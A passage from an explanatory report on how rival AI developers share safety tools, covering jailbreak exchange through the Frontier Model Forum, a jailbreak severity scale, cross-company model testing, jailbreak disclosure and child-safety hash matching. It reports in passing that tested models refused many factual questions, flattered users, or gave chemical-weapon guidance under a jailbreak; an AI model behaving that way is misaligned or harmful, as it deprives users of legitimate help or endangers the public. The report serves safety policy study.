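ROOST's funding also gives it a conflict of interest. In OpenAI's announcement of gpt-oss-safeguard, ROOST's chief technology officer, Vinay Rao, praised the model as skilful at understanding different policies. He may well be right, but OpenAI backs ROOST, which helped prepare the model. Independent tests such as SafePyramid are better evidence of how well the model understands policies.

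### What the same companies run themselves

OpenAI offers the clearest comparison between public and internal safety tools because it tested them together. Its internal model, Safety Reasoner, scored about six points higher than the larger public model when applying several policies at once. Safety Reasoner also checks images and videos from Sora 2, whereas the public gpt-oss-safeguard handles only text. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select relevant content for Safety Reasoner to review. A company that downloads gpt-oss-safeguard gets a model closely related to Safety Reasoner but has to supply the classifiers itself. It also has to write most of the rules, since OpenAI states that its published teen policies "do not reflect the full extent" of its internal ones.

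Google's public and production tools differ more. The public tool, ShieldGemma, classifies text and can be used with any chatbot, while the activation probes that Kramár and colleagues developed for Gemini are private and specific to that model.

Meta comes closer to releasing the safety tools it uses itself. When it announced Llama Guard 4, it also offered the classifier on its Llama API, which runs Llama models for developers. But Meta's consumer chatbot must need more than this classifier, because Llama Guard 4 is optimized for English, can't judge an image without accompanying text, and doesn't support AI-generated images, which the chatbot can produce.

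Zentropi, a smaller company, offers a classifier for download and also sells access to it through its own servers. *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) introduced this open-weight model, which checks text against many written policies at once. Zentropi reports that some of the largest websites already use its CoPE models in production. Attackers can practise on the weights, but they can't learn a particular website's rules from them, because each customer writes its own.

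## Confidential exchange between companies

A company that keeps its attack records private mainly for security can still share them confidentially with a competitor. The best evidence of whether companies do this comes from the Frontier Model Forum, whose six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025.

### What the agreement covers

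According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum spent a year working out the agreement's terms with its members' experts and lawyers. It had already tried simpler ways of sharing information. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, for example, the Forum alerted researchers doing similar work at the other companies.

Members can share three kinds of information.

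| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that weaken a model's safety or security | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data |
| Threats | Attempts to manipulate a model or get unauthorized access to it | Suspected attackers, their methods and the traces they leave |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause harm on a large scale | Help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, acting without human control |

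The agreement targets serious risks to national security and public safety, so it presumably doesn't cover a trick that makes a shop's chatbot invent discounts. Members also have a commercial reason to share, because a catastrophe would hurt every developer.

### How a jailbreak reaches a competitor

The Forum has not published its step-by-step procedure, but its rules suggest a rough outline. Suppose Microsoft's testers find a jailbreak, a way of wording questions that gets a model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, and they suspect it works on other companies' models too. The agreement is voluntary, so Microsoft first decides whether to share the jailbreak. If it fits one of the three categories, Microsoft can send it through the Forum's confidential system to the teams at other companies that build the relevant safeguards.

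Google may use the shared jailbreak only for the nine purposes listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). For example, Google could test its own models with the jailbreak, improve its monitoring, or have a model write similar examples and train on them to close a known gap. It couldn't use the jailbreak to make Gemini a better chatbot in general.

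These limits also protect intellectual property, because attack records can reveal how a competitor's model behaves. Together with the narrow scope, they help keep the exchange within antitrust law. But an engineer who learns from a rival's records how to avoid wrongful refusals can't forget it when working on a product, and the Forum has not explained publicly how it would detect a breach.

### Results without numbers

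In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and "enhanced safety protocols", a term it did not define. It said they had also used the exchange to write guidance on dual-use prompts, questions that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and to build evaluation datasets for biological and cyber risks. Companies usually keep test content to themselves, but here competitors appear to have built safety tooling together as well as exchanging warnings.

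It is still unknown how much the companies exchanged, or how quickly. In May the Frontier Model Forum reported "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms" but gave no examples. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives the organization's revenue ($3 million in the second year) but no figures on sharing. The public description would fit six companies exchanging a few old jailbreaks a year about as well as six exchanging thousands.

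The members also have a financial interest in a favorable account of the exchange. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, they fund the Forum through fees and their representatives oversee it.

Members have no duty to share, so each could take more than it gives. In a hypothetical example, preparing a jailbreak for the exchange costs the finder $20,000 in staff time and saves each of the other five members $10,000. The group gains $30,000, but the finder loses $20,000 unless the others share in return. Companies that deal with one another for years can sustain cooperation if they can see who contributes. The public can't see this, though members may be able to.

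In February the Forum also said it planned to try sharing with other frontier developers and to distribute safety tools too sensitive to publish. In May it still described both as future work. In June, in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director named the same six members. In September the May brief was still the newest item about information sharing on the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page. The Forum could have distributed a sensitive tool without announcing it.

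Outsiders hold some hazardous test material through a separate programme, the AI Safety Fund, which the Forum now manages. The fund supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about troubleshooting experiments with viruses. Its creators at the non-profit SecureBio make it available to developers' safety teams, regulators and academic researchers. Another funded project produced about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, which at the end of 2025 were awaiting a review for information hazards.

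### A shared scale for jailbreaks

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presented the Forum's most visible recent product, a jailbreak rating method that anyone can use. Assessors consider how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of task it works on, how easy it is to use in an attack and how easy it is to discover. The headline of Ferreira (2026), *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, likens the method to CVSS, the scoring system that security teams use for ordinary software flaws.

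The four criteria closely match those in the draft Anthropic had published after the trouble over Fable 5. The draft's scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone knew of it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner can find Log4Shell.

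Exchanging jailbreaks is more useful when companies rate their severity on a common scale. A company that receives 1,000 jailbreaks has to choose which to fix first, and the sender's idea of "critical" may not match its own. The Forum plans to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and is taking public comments until December 21. So far the rating method covers only cyber jailbreaks, and publishing the method does not require any company to reveal a jailbreak.

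Anthropic and the Trump administration disagreed about the severity of a jailbreak that Amazon discovered in June 2026. The discovery led the administration to restrict exports of Anthropic's most advanced models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), which cited the *Wall Street Journal*. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals and anyone outside the United States from using the models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from the public. Anthropic officials argued that the jailbreak was fairly simple and that other models could do the same, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom Anthropic shared Amazon's report, thought the government had overreacted.

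Amazon and Anthropic are both members of the Forum, but it isn't publicly known whether Amazon used the Forum's channel. The agreement's nine permitted uses don't include telling the government, so a member might not be free to pass on a jailbreak it received through the exchange. This limit doesn't cover jailbreaks that the member's own researchers found. A company can therefore share its weaknesses under the agreement and still have another member report a different weakness to the White House.

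### Sharing against distillation

The best-documented recent exchange concerns distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a rival's model. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 6, 2026) reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation attempts that broke their terms of service.

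The companies had already made their concerns public. On February 12, OpenAI wrote to a House committee about the problem, and Google published a report that covered it. Anthropic published its own account on February 23, the same day the Forum published a brief on the subject.

Distillation threatens the companies' revenue, since a developer that copies an expensive model can sell a similar one for less. Meserole presented it to Congress as a security problem, arguing that distillation transfers a model's abilities but not its safeguards, so criminals can use those abilities without restriction if the developer releases the copy openly. The argument is reasonable and helps justify including distillation in an agreement about public safety, but it also supports what the companies would want for commercial reasons.

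Distillation is an unusually easy case for cooperation between rivals. If a bank drops OpenAI after a scandal, Anthropic may win the contract. But if a Chinese developer copies Gemini and undercuts everyone's prices, Anthropic and OpenAI lose customers as well as Google. Each company therefore benefits when the others defend themselves. Warning rivals about suspicious accounts also takes little effort and doesn't reveal how to build a better model. The episode shows that competitors will cooperate when their revenue is at stake, but it is weak evidence of whether they would hand over a classifier that cost millions to develop.

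Lawyers influenced even this easy case. Two months after the Bloomberg report, Meserole was still asking for clearer antitrust guidance, especially on distillation.

The exchange has not stopped the copying. The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reported that Chinese developers rushed to Gemini after Anthropic and OpenAI made distillation harder. In November, AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carried a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, including academic papers, patents and job advertisements. The review found that Chinese organizations were using American models' outputs in increasingly sophisticated ways.

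Neither report isolates the effect of sharing, and the copying might have been worse without it. But although Google was part of the exchange, the other companies' warnings evidently didn't keep the copiers away from Gemini. The copiers may have used new accounts that the warnings didn't cover, or Google may have been slower to act on the warnings. In either case, a company benefits less from learning what a rival has detected than from having the rival's detection system.

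### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both used the same interfaces as ordinary programmers, but each company relaxed some of its external safeguards so that filters wouldn't interrupt the other's tests.

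In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. A lawyer checking a citation may prefer no answer to an invented case, but someone with a casual question may accept more mistakes to get more answers. The Claude models followed system prompts well when a user's message conflicted with them, but they resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini.

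Anthropic used simulated conversations to look for behaviour such as flattering users or helping them do harm. It concluded that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to cooperate with harmful requests. All the models except o3 had some tendency to flatter users. A company is more believable when the test results it publishes sometimes favour a competitor.

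The two companies did not aim for an exact comparison, and both had released newer models by the time the results came out. Neither had to share its tests, classifiers or weights. Anyone can pay to use a competitor's model and test it, as Anthropic later did with Petri, so each company mainly gave the other permission and weaker filters. The weaker filters were still valuable because outsiders usually can't tell whether a safe answer comes from the model or from a filter around it.

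It is unclear whether the companies have repeated the exercise. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was doing safety work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which may or may not include a repeat.

### Who is left out

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists three conditions for joining. A company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have a record of safety work, and commit to funding the Forum's efforts for at least three years. A start-up that runs a downloaded model on its website would fail the first condition and might struggle to meet the third.

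Security gives the Forum a good reason to keep the group small. If each company that holds a set of jailbreaks has a yearly chance *q* of leaking it, and the leaks are independent, then for *n* companies

**chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ**

If each company had a 1% chance of a leak each year, an invented figure, the chance of at least one leak would be about 6% with six companies and about 26% with thirty. Smaller companies may also have weaker security than Google or Microsoft. And a jailbreak that unlocks help with a weapon matters less for a start-up whose model can't give much of that help, though this becomes less true as smaller developers' models improve.

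The Forum can also sort material by how dangerous it is. Its 2025 guidance on biological tests divides information into what the public should see, what only trusted experts should see and what a company should keep private. Dividing information about jailbreaks in a similar way would let a smaller developer receive a general warning about a new technique without the working prompts or the dangerous answers.

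*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that outside researchers who find jailbreaks often have no safe way to report them. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but participants must sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's covers even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed.

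Someone who reports a jailbreak to Anthropic under those terms may therefore not be free to warn OpenAI, even if the same technique works on ChatGPT. Anthropic could pass the warning on through the Forum, but it doesn't have to. (For cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, Anthropic now runs a more open programme, and researchers can report the same technique to other developers.)

Adding companies to the exchange would help only if they acted on what they learned. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI, now called SpaceXAI, which is not a Forum member. The email included redacted evidence that the company's model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

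### What outsiders could safely check

The Forum publishes no totals, and the danger of publishing jailbreaks doesn't explain why. An attacker would learn almost nothing from the number of jailbreaks members exchanged last year, the share that worked on more than one company's models, or the typical time to fix them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the Forum to reveal how much members use the channel. Lantern, an exchange of child-safety warnings between technology companies, already publishes yearly figures.

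The Frontier Model Forum's best argument for confidentiality, made in its May brief, is that companies will share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive position. A count of unfixed jailbreaks at a named company could help someone sue it. But combined totals for all six members would be much less risky, and they would show whether the exchange was growing or shrinking. Keeping count allowed an inspector general to discover the decline of the American government's programme for sharing cyber threats.

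Officials may know more than the public, since many developers have separate voluntary channels with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, but the Forum could publish totals without waiting for it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave go further and propose an independent clearinghouse that would accept jailbreaks from anyone. It would rate each one, warn every affected developer at the same time, and let the finder publish after the companies had a reasonable time to fix it. It would also report how common and severe jailbreaks were and how long each developer took to respond. The proposal is modelled on the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988.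 In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the same centre, though AI developers still decide whether to respond to the reports.

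## Shared tools for child protection

Child protection already has a clearing house roughly like the one Barton-Cooper and Gleave want for jailbreaks. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit, has taken reports of online abuse since 1998. In 2009 Microsoft gave it a tool for recognizing known abuse images, and technology companies have shared such tools ever since, including companies that share little else.

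### How hash matching works

Offenders often circulate the same photographs for years. Hash matching lets a company find the copies without holding the originals.

An analyst at NCMEC, a hotline or a police force confirms that an image shows abuse. Software then reduces the image to a fingerprint, or hash, which goes on a list for companies. When someone uploads a photograph, the company computes its hash and compares it with those on the list. If it is close enough to one of them, a trained reviewer looks at the photograph, and the company removes it and reports it to NCMEC, which makes the report available to the police.

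An ordinary hash is no good for this. As ICMEC's *PhotoDNA* explains, resizing an image or saving it in another format gives it a completely new hash, even if it looks the same. Companies therefore use perceptual hashes, which change only slightly when the image does. Ofcom's *Perceptual hashing technology*, from Britain's online safety regulator, describes a simple kind that divides an image into squares and records whether each is brighter or darker than average. A grid of 8 by 8 squares gives 64 such answers, and software can compare two images by counting:

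**distance = number of squares with different answers; match if distance ≤ t**

Adding a small mark to an image might change 3 of the 64 answers, while an unrelated photograph would differ in about 32. With the limit *t* set at 8, the software would catch the altered copy and ignore the unrelated photograph. A higher limit would catch more heavily edited copies but also flag more innocent pictures.

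Microsoft Research and Dartmouth College developed PhotoDNA, the tool Microsoft donated. It converts an image to greyscale, lays a grid over it and gives each square a number based on how sharply the brightness changes there. In 2021 the computer scientist Anish Athalye trained a neural network to rebuild blurry thumbnails from PhotoDNA hashes. Microsoft's statement that nobody can recreate an image from its hash is therefore a little too strong, and the lists of hashes need some protection too.

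The table lists some of the tools now available. Most of them appear in *Build with child safety in mind*, OpenAI's guide for developers.

| Tool | Provider | What a company gets | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDQ | Meta | Code for making hashes | Anyone |
| PhotoDNA | Microsoft | Software for making and comparing hashes | Approved organizations |
| Hash lists | NCMEC | Hashes of known images | Online services that contact NCMEC |
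| Image Intercept | Internet Watch Foundation | A matching service | Eligible small businesses and start-ups |
| Safer | Thorn, a child-protection non-profit | Matching and classifiers | Customers |
| Content Safety API | Google | A review priority for each image or video | Approved organizations |
| Image classifier | OpenAI | Scores for new images | Approved organizations |

Access gets more restricted as the tools get closer to the images. Anyone can download the code for PDQ, but the hash lists go only to companies with a use for them, and none of these providers shares the images.

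### What the law requires and forbids

Since the late 1990s, American law has required online services to report child abuse images they find. A very large service that knowingly fails to do so can now be fined up to $850,000 for a first offence. The law limits companies' liability for reporting, and it lets NCMEC give them hashes, but only to help stop the exploitation of children.

American companies don't have to search for child sexual abuse images. If the government made them search, courts might treat them as its agents and exclude evidence they found without a warrant. Britain does require some sites to search, and Ofcom has extended its hash-matching rules to more of them, including pornography services. *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026) reports that large platforms will also have to look for images nobody has identified before, though only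 in content that users share publicly. Those rules take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them.

Possessing child sexual abuse images is a crime in most countries, which makes ordinary safety work difficult. A company can pay people to write thousands of attacks on a chatbot and keep the results, but it can't lawfully collect abuse images in the same way to train a classifier. It also can't lawfully prompt its own image model for such images to test whether the model refuses.

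In a November 2025 letter, the British Home Office minister Lord Hanson wrote that companies that wanted to run such tests were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk." The government proposed letting ministers authorize AI developers and charities, such as the British hotline the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), to run the tests. The proposal became part of the Crime and Policing Act, which received Royal Assent on April 29, 2026.

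The act lets the government make regulations that give approved testers a defence against specified offences, but it doesn't itself authorize testing. According to Hanson, the regulations can cover tests for grooming advice, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent, as well as for child abuse images. The government also planned to have experts design safeguards against leaks and to protect the researchers' wellbeing.

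The same act creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to produce child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. A UK government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), explains that the testing defence could let approved organizations hold these tools to study them. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* itself also protects anyone who can prove that they acted to prevent or investigate crime, but few companies would want to rely on proving this after being charged. Advance permission gives them much more certainty. The offence was not yet in force in August.

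### Warnings between platforms

An abuser may meet a child in a game, move the conversation to a messaging app and demand money through a payment service. Each company sees only part of this. Since August 2023, companies have been able to exchange warnings through Lantern, a programme that the Tech Coalition, an industry group, launched after a two-year pilot.

The warnings, called signals, can be hashes, web addresses, code words or details of suspicious accounts. A company that receives one checks whether anyone has broken its rules. Tech Coalition's *Advancing child safety through signal sharing* explains that Lantern doesn't trigger automatic bans. This matters because the data can be personal. BSR, a consultancy that assessed Lantern's effects on human rights, noted that signals may include names, dates of birth and contact details, and a mistaken signal could follow an innocent person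 from one platform to the next.

Companies must pass a compliance review and sign a legal agreement before joining Lantern. Governments, police forces, charities and researchers can't take part. It now has 35 participants, including Meta, Reddit, Nintendo, Spotify and PayPal. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI had joined.

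The table compares the figures for the past two full years, using Tech Coalition's *Lantern 2025 transparency report* for the second.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participating companies | 26 | 31 |
| New signals | Nearly 300,000 | Nearly 1 million |
| Action against accounts | More than 100,000 | 31,504 |
| Action against web addresses | More than 135,000 | 27,646 |
| Action against pieces of content | More than 7,000 | 17,778 |

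The number of signals more than tripled while the total number of actions fell by about two-thirds, which shows why the number of signals is a poor measure of success. Lantern didn't necessarily become less useful, because one batch of web addresses can lead to thousands of quick removals, while a single account may take weeks to investigate and lead to an arrest.

Some participants also contributed much less than others. Only 23 of the 31 companies met the Tech Coalition's standard for engagement in 2025, although this was nearly twice as many as the year before. Three of the participants were financial institutions, which can receive signals but not send them.

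Lantern runs on ThreatExchange, which Meta developed, so competitors evidently don't insist on a neutral host. They may accept this because a signal reveals little about how a company's products work. Members mostly share what they have detected and keep their detection systems to themselves. But the Tech Coalition develops some tools itself, such as a classifier for grooming in Korean.

### A classifier for new images

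Hash matching can't recognize an image that no analyst has seen. ROOST attributes much of the new material to generative AI and to sextortion, in which someone blackmails a victim with sexual images. AI-generated images are still a small share of all child sexual abuse material (CSAM), according to Safer by Thorn's *What is AI-Generated CSAM?* (2026). The IWF acted on 426 reports of such images in the first ten months of 2025, while its reports of all kinds for the full year totaled 311,610. But the number of AI-generated videos the IWF identified rose from about 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025.

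To find new abuse images, a company needs a classifier trained on examples. OpenAI had been using Thorn's classifier, among other tools, on uploaded content. For the classifier it released in November 2026, OpenAI worked with NCMEC, which gave it controlled access to data from past cases for training and testing. OpenAI could hardly have assembled such a collection lawfully on its own.

The classifier estimates whether an image shows abuse and whether it is AI-generated. Investigators can use the second estimate to help decide whether there is a real child to find, though an AI-generated image may be an altered photograph of a real child.

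In a test on images uploaded by users, OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. If the old tool flagged 10,000 images and 1,000 were abusive, the new one would flag 5,200 and still find about 1,000. The share of correct flags would rise from 10% to about 19%, and reviewers would look at far fewer images of other people's children.

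Outside companies also tried the classifier. At fal, which hosts image-generating models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At invideo AI, which makes video software, a quarter of flagged cases led to a ban. These results aren't comparable, because the companies counted different things and had different users. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of drawings and animations that sexualize children.

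Approved organizations use the classifier through OpenAI's servers and don't receive its weights. This keeps offenders from testing ways to evade it on a private copy, and it lets OpenAI replace the model for everyone at once. But a competitor using the classifier has to send its users' images to OpenAI. The model card has a section on "additional internal signals for severe subcategories", which suggests that OpenAI keeps some of the classifier's outputs for its own use.

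A small company could still fail to qualify for access because it has no way to review and report what the classifier finds. ROOST's Coop, which worked with the classifier from the first day, puts flagged images in a queue for reviewers, records their decisions, handles appeals and sends reports to NCMEC. Companies run it on their own computers, and ROOST describes it as the only free tool that handles both review and reporting. Coop also works with hash matching and Google's Content Safety API.

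This may help small platforms as much as the classifier itself does. A few companies make most of the reports to child-safety hotlines, while thousands of registered services report little or nothing. Some of these services may prefer not to look for abuse, and better software won't change that. ROOST thinks many would report more if they had the tools, and warns that the number of reports could then rise even if the amount of abuse didn't.

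### The risk of publishing a weakness

According to ROOST, OpenAI's model card was the first for a classifier of this kind. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the test. The classifier was also weaker on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI had not tested it on video.

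Publishing the figures was risky because no competitor had published any. Customers and journalists could see that OpenAI's classifier worked less well for Black children but could not tell whether the alternatives were worse. The figures could also help someone sue OpenAI. Several people from ROOST and elsewhere had earlier called this problem a "tragedy of first movers", in which everyone would benefit if all providers published their results, but the first to do so faces the criticism alone.

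Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for publishing the figures and argue that it should now investigate the cause and show improvement. One of them, Camille François, works for ROOST, which OpenAI helps to fund, but their main argument doesn't depend on OpenAI's motives, since nobody can correct a disparity, or tell whether it is shrinking, without measuring it.

Platforms can use the figures immediately. A platform that relied on the classifier alone could lower its threshold, accept more false alarms and hire more reviewers. It couldn't easily lower the threshold only for images of Black children, because it would first need another model to guess the child's race. The card also explains why a classifier that looks precise on test data may raise many more false alarms on real traffic, which helps a platform estimate how many reviewers it needs.

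Other developers can run the same comparison on their own classifiers. Classifiers trained on other collections, such as the British police's Child Abuse Image Database, which holds millions of files, may give a different result. That would give the holders of the data a clue to what NCMEC's examples lack. ROOST has begun independent research on the accuracy of these tools, and OpenAI calls for a shared test in its card. Coop displays a model card for every outside tool it connects to and leaves the fields blank when the provider has published nothing.

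### What could carry over to biological and cyber misuse

Rivals could cooperate on child protection because they largely agreed on what to look for. Countries' laws differ on drawings and other borderline cases, but a photograph of a child being abused is illegal whoever has it. By contrast, many biology questions have both legitimate and harmful uses. The two overlap even more in cybersecurity, because defenders test their own systems with the same code that criminals use to attack them. Companies could start by sharing tools for detecting extreme cases, such as recipes for nerve agents.

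Hash matching would be less useful in both fields. A cropped abuse photograph remains recognizable, but rewording a prompt defeats an ordinary hash. A perceptual hash wouldn't solve this, because two prompts with the same purpose may have no words in common.

Child protection's legal duty to report would be easier to copy than its definition of what to report. Congress could require developers to report serious attempts to get help with a biological weapon, and protect them from liability for doing so. In child protection, the reporting duty and the clearing house both preceded PhotoDNA by about a decade, so companies that received the tool already had to deal with the material and knew where to send it. This order doesn't prove that the law caused the sharing, and companies later set up Lantern without a new legal requirement. Ofcom's latest decisions also suggest a limit to what regulators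 can require. Ofcom dropped a plan to make platforms detect fraud automatically because, Martin reports, it had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools for child abuse images.

Biosecurity and cybersecurity already have some trusted data holders. SecureBio controls access to its virology test, and the CERT Coordination Center has handled reports of software flaws for decades. Neither has nearly as much control over the training data as NCMEC does. AI developers depend on NCMEC because they can't lawfully build their own collections of abuse images. They can lawfully keep their own records of biological and cyber attacks, so a clearing house for those records would have to attract companies that can manage without it.

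The lack of commercial rivalry would be the hardest condition to reproduce. Few people choose a chatbot for how well it detects child abuse images, but biologists and programmers care how often a safeguard interrupts their work, as Anthropic found with Fable 5. A developer whose biological or cyber classifier rarely interrupts users therefore gives up more of an advantage by sharing it than OpenAI did by sharing its image classifier.

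## Pressure from governments and the public

Companies already had a legal duty to report child abuse images when they began sharing tools for finding them. Since 2025 the European Union and three American states have adopted reporting rules for the most severe risks from AI, such as help with weapons and loss of human control. Officials and the public have also pressed rival developers to work together on safety. So far this pressure has produced many documents and, in Illinois, a requirement for outside audits, but it has led developers to share very few tools with each other.

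### Disclosure laws in three states

SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). It imposes its strictest requirements on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risks, reduce them and protect their model weights from theft. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

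Some information goes only to the authorities. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The largest companies also send the office regular confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

None of this requires a company to give anyone a classifier, a test or an attack record. The law's main provisions use the words "encouraged, but not required" twice, once for disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice and once for reports of incidents involving less powerful models. A company must explain how its framework incorporates "industry-consensus best practices". This gives developers a reason to write such practices together, but they can do that without exchanging any software.

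The law also lets companies redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger public safety or their own cybersecurity. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A developer can therefore keep its classifier secret for commercial or security reasons, but if it cuts details from a required report, readers should at least learn which reason it gives.

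The only shared resource that the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) provides for is infrastructure. If the state provides the money, a group set up under the bill would design CalCompute, a public computing cluster for developing safe and equitable AI.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Like California's law, it requires disclosure but doesn't make companies share tools.

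Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. It goes further than the other two laws by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start in 2028. The law also has detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

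Illinois lawmakers also added procedures for protecting proprietary information when they amended the bill after hearing concerns from Anthropic, Republican senators and others, according to the Daily Herald. Like California's law, the final version encourages disclosure beyond the minimum, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

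| Rules | What large developers publish | What they report to authorities | Sharing tools with other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Framework, report on each new model | Incidents within 15 days, internal risks every three months | No duty |
| New York RAISE Act | Framework | Incidents within 72 hours | No duty |
| Illinois SB 315 | Framework, report on each new model, audit results from 2028 | Incidents within 72 hours | No duty |
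| EU code of practice | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Full framework and model reports, incidents within 2 to 15 days | Mentioned as useful, no duty |

These laws are only partly responsible for the documents that companies now publish. According to SB 53's opening findings, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them did so consistently. The law mostly made an existing practice compulsory. Its effect should be clearest when a company would rather skip a report. Google faced only criticism when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card in 2025, but a large developer that did the same today would probably be breaking California law.

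Congress could remove one obstacle to sharing by passing the Banks and Schiff antitrust proposal, which would allow but not require companies to exchange tools.

### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

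Under the safety chapter, a company gives the EU's AI Office a framework and, for each model, a report. It publishes summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce the risks, and may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm, for example two days if a model has severely disrupted critical infrastructure and ten if someone has died.

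The code comes closer than the state laws to encouraging companies to share tools. Its introductory principles say that collaboration can be efficient, for example when companies share evaluation methods or infrastructure. They also mention agreements to exchange information about risks. But these principles only guide how companies should read the code's commitments, none of which requires a company to share a tool with a competitor.

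The example is also modest, because developers and governments were already sharing evaluation software before the code existed. Anthropic released its auditing tool Petri about three months after the code came out, but the company had used similar auditing agents in its exchange of tests with OpenAI that summer, so the code probably didn't prompt the release.

### Promises to the White House

Pressure from the White House in 2023 may have had more effect. On July 21, seven American developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. They promised to share information about attempts to get around their safeguards, and to set up or join a forum for developing common safety standards. Five days later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, whose members have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks.

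The Forum closely matches what the companies promised, but they can hardly have planned it in five days. Their talks with the White House may have led them to create it, or they may have promised something they already intended to do.

The members also didn't sign their information-sharing agreement until March 2025. By then President Trump had revoked Biden's main executive order on AI, and the White House was putting much less pressure on developers over safety. Government pressure may have helped create the Forum, but it doesn't easily explain why members started using it to exchange attack data. The commercial and security reasons for sharing probably mattered more.

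### A classifier built with a nuclear agency

Anthropic's work with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons stockpile, produced a safety tool. The NNSA began testing Claude for dangerous nuclear knowledge in April 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a leading AI model in a top-secret environment.

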